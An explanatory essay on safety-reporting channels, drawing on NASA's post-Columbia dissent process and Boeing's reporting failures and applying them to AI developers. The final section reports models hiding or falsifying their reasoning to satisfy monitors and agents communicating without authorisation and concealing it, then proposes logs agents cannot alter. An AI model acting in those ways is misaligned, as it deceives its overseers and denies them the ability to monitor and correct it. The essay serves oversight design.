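
On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers who saw the film asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of a possibly grave danger but never sent it, because he didn't want to bypass his managers. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. NASA had 16 days between the foam strike and the accident, about the same as the average gap between Google's recent models.

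The accident investigators found that managers had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. The evaluator with doubts about a biological test faces the same problem. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

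NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists, and later moved much of it to the engineering departments at its centres. It also adopted a formal dissent procedure in which the two sides write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends, then take it to higher management, if necessary up to the head of the agency. For a dispute about a model test, such a statement could fit on a page. Both sides could confirm how many attempts the testers made and which tools the model had, so the decision-maker would only have to judge whether that testing was enough.

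The new arrangements faced a serious test in 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam could come off and destroy it. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, and Discovery flew safely in July.

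One safe flight can't show that Griffin judged the risk correctly. But the procedure ensured that he heard the objection from named experts before launch and had to answer it, which Rocha's unsent email could not do. The procedure did not give the dissenters a veto, so a developer that wants safety staff to be able to stop a launch has to give them that power explicitly.

### Why Boeing's reporting system fell short

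An FAA expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and other employees had very different impressions of the company's safety culture, and that staff were confused about which of its several reporting systems to use and when. An AI developer could avoid that confusion by having one entry point for every kind of concern, where managers also file the concerns they hear.

The panel considered it an improvement that certification staff no longer reported to the business units they checked, but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide furloughs. A developer that moves its evaluators out of the product team should therefore also check who sets their bonuses.

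In January 2024, a month before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing later said that reports through Speak Up had risen by more than 500% in the following months compared with the year before. The company had urged staff to speak up, and the increase may show growing trust, but it came too late to give warning of the accident. It also suggests that many employees had already known of problems worth reporting, or had not thought them serious enough to report until after the accident.

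### When AI agents do much of the research

Every channel depends on a person noticing the problem, and AI agents are taking over work in which several people would have seen it. Suppose six evaluators see a flawed test and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. If one person supervises agents that run the same test, the chance falls to 30%. The real difference is probably smaller, because people in a group often leave reporting to someone else. But the single supervisor also could not stay anonymous.

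The supervisor may not see the flaw at all. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. NPR reports that OpenAI's agents communicated with each other without authorisation over the summer and tried to hide it. An engineer who reads only an agent's summary of its own experiment may have nothing to report, even if the channel is good.

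A developer can partly make up for the missing witnesses by keeping complete logs that agents can't alter, having a second person read a random sample of them, and sending serious automated alerts to the duty officer as well as the project's manager. These steps matter more as teams shrink, because if only the manager receives an alert and ignores it, nobody else will know to follow it up.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, states that some models working inside the company can also escalate concerns directly, and that Anthropic is trying to expand their options. An agent that reads every log could notice a weak test that a busy supervisor missed. Staff would still need to check its report against the logs, since the model could be mistaken or trying to influence the decision. The company should also count these reports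 separately, so that many automated warnings don't bury the few from people.
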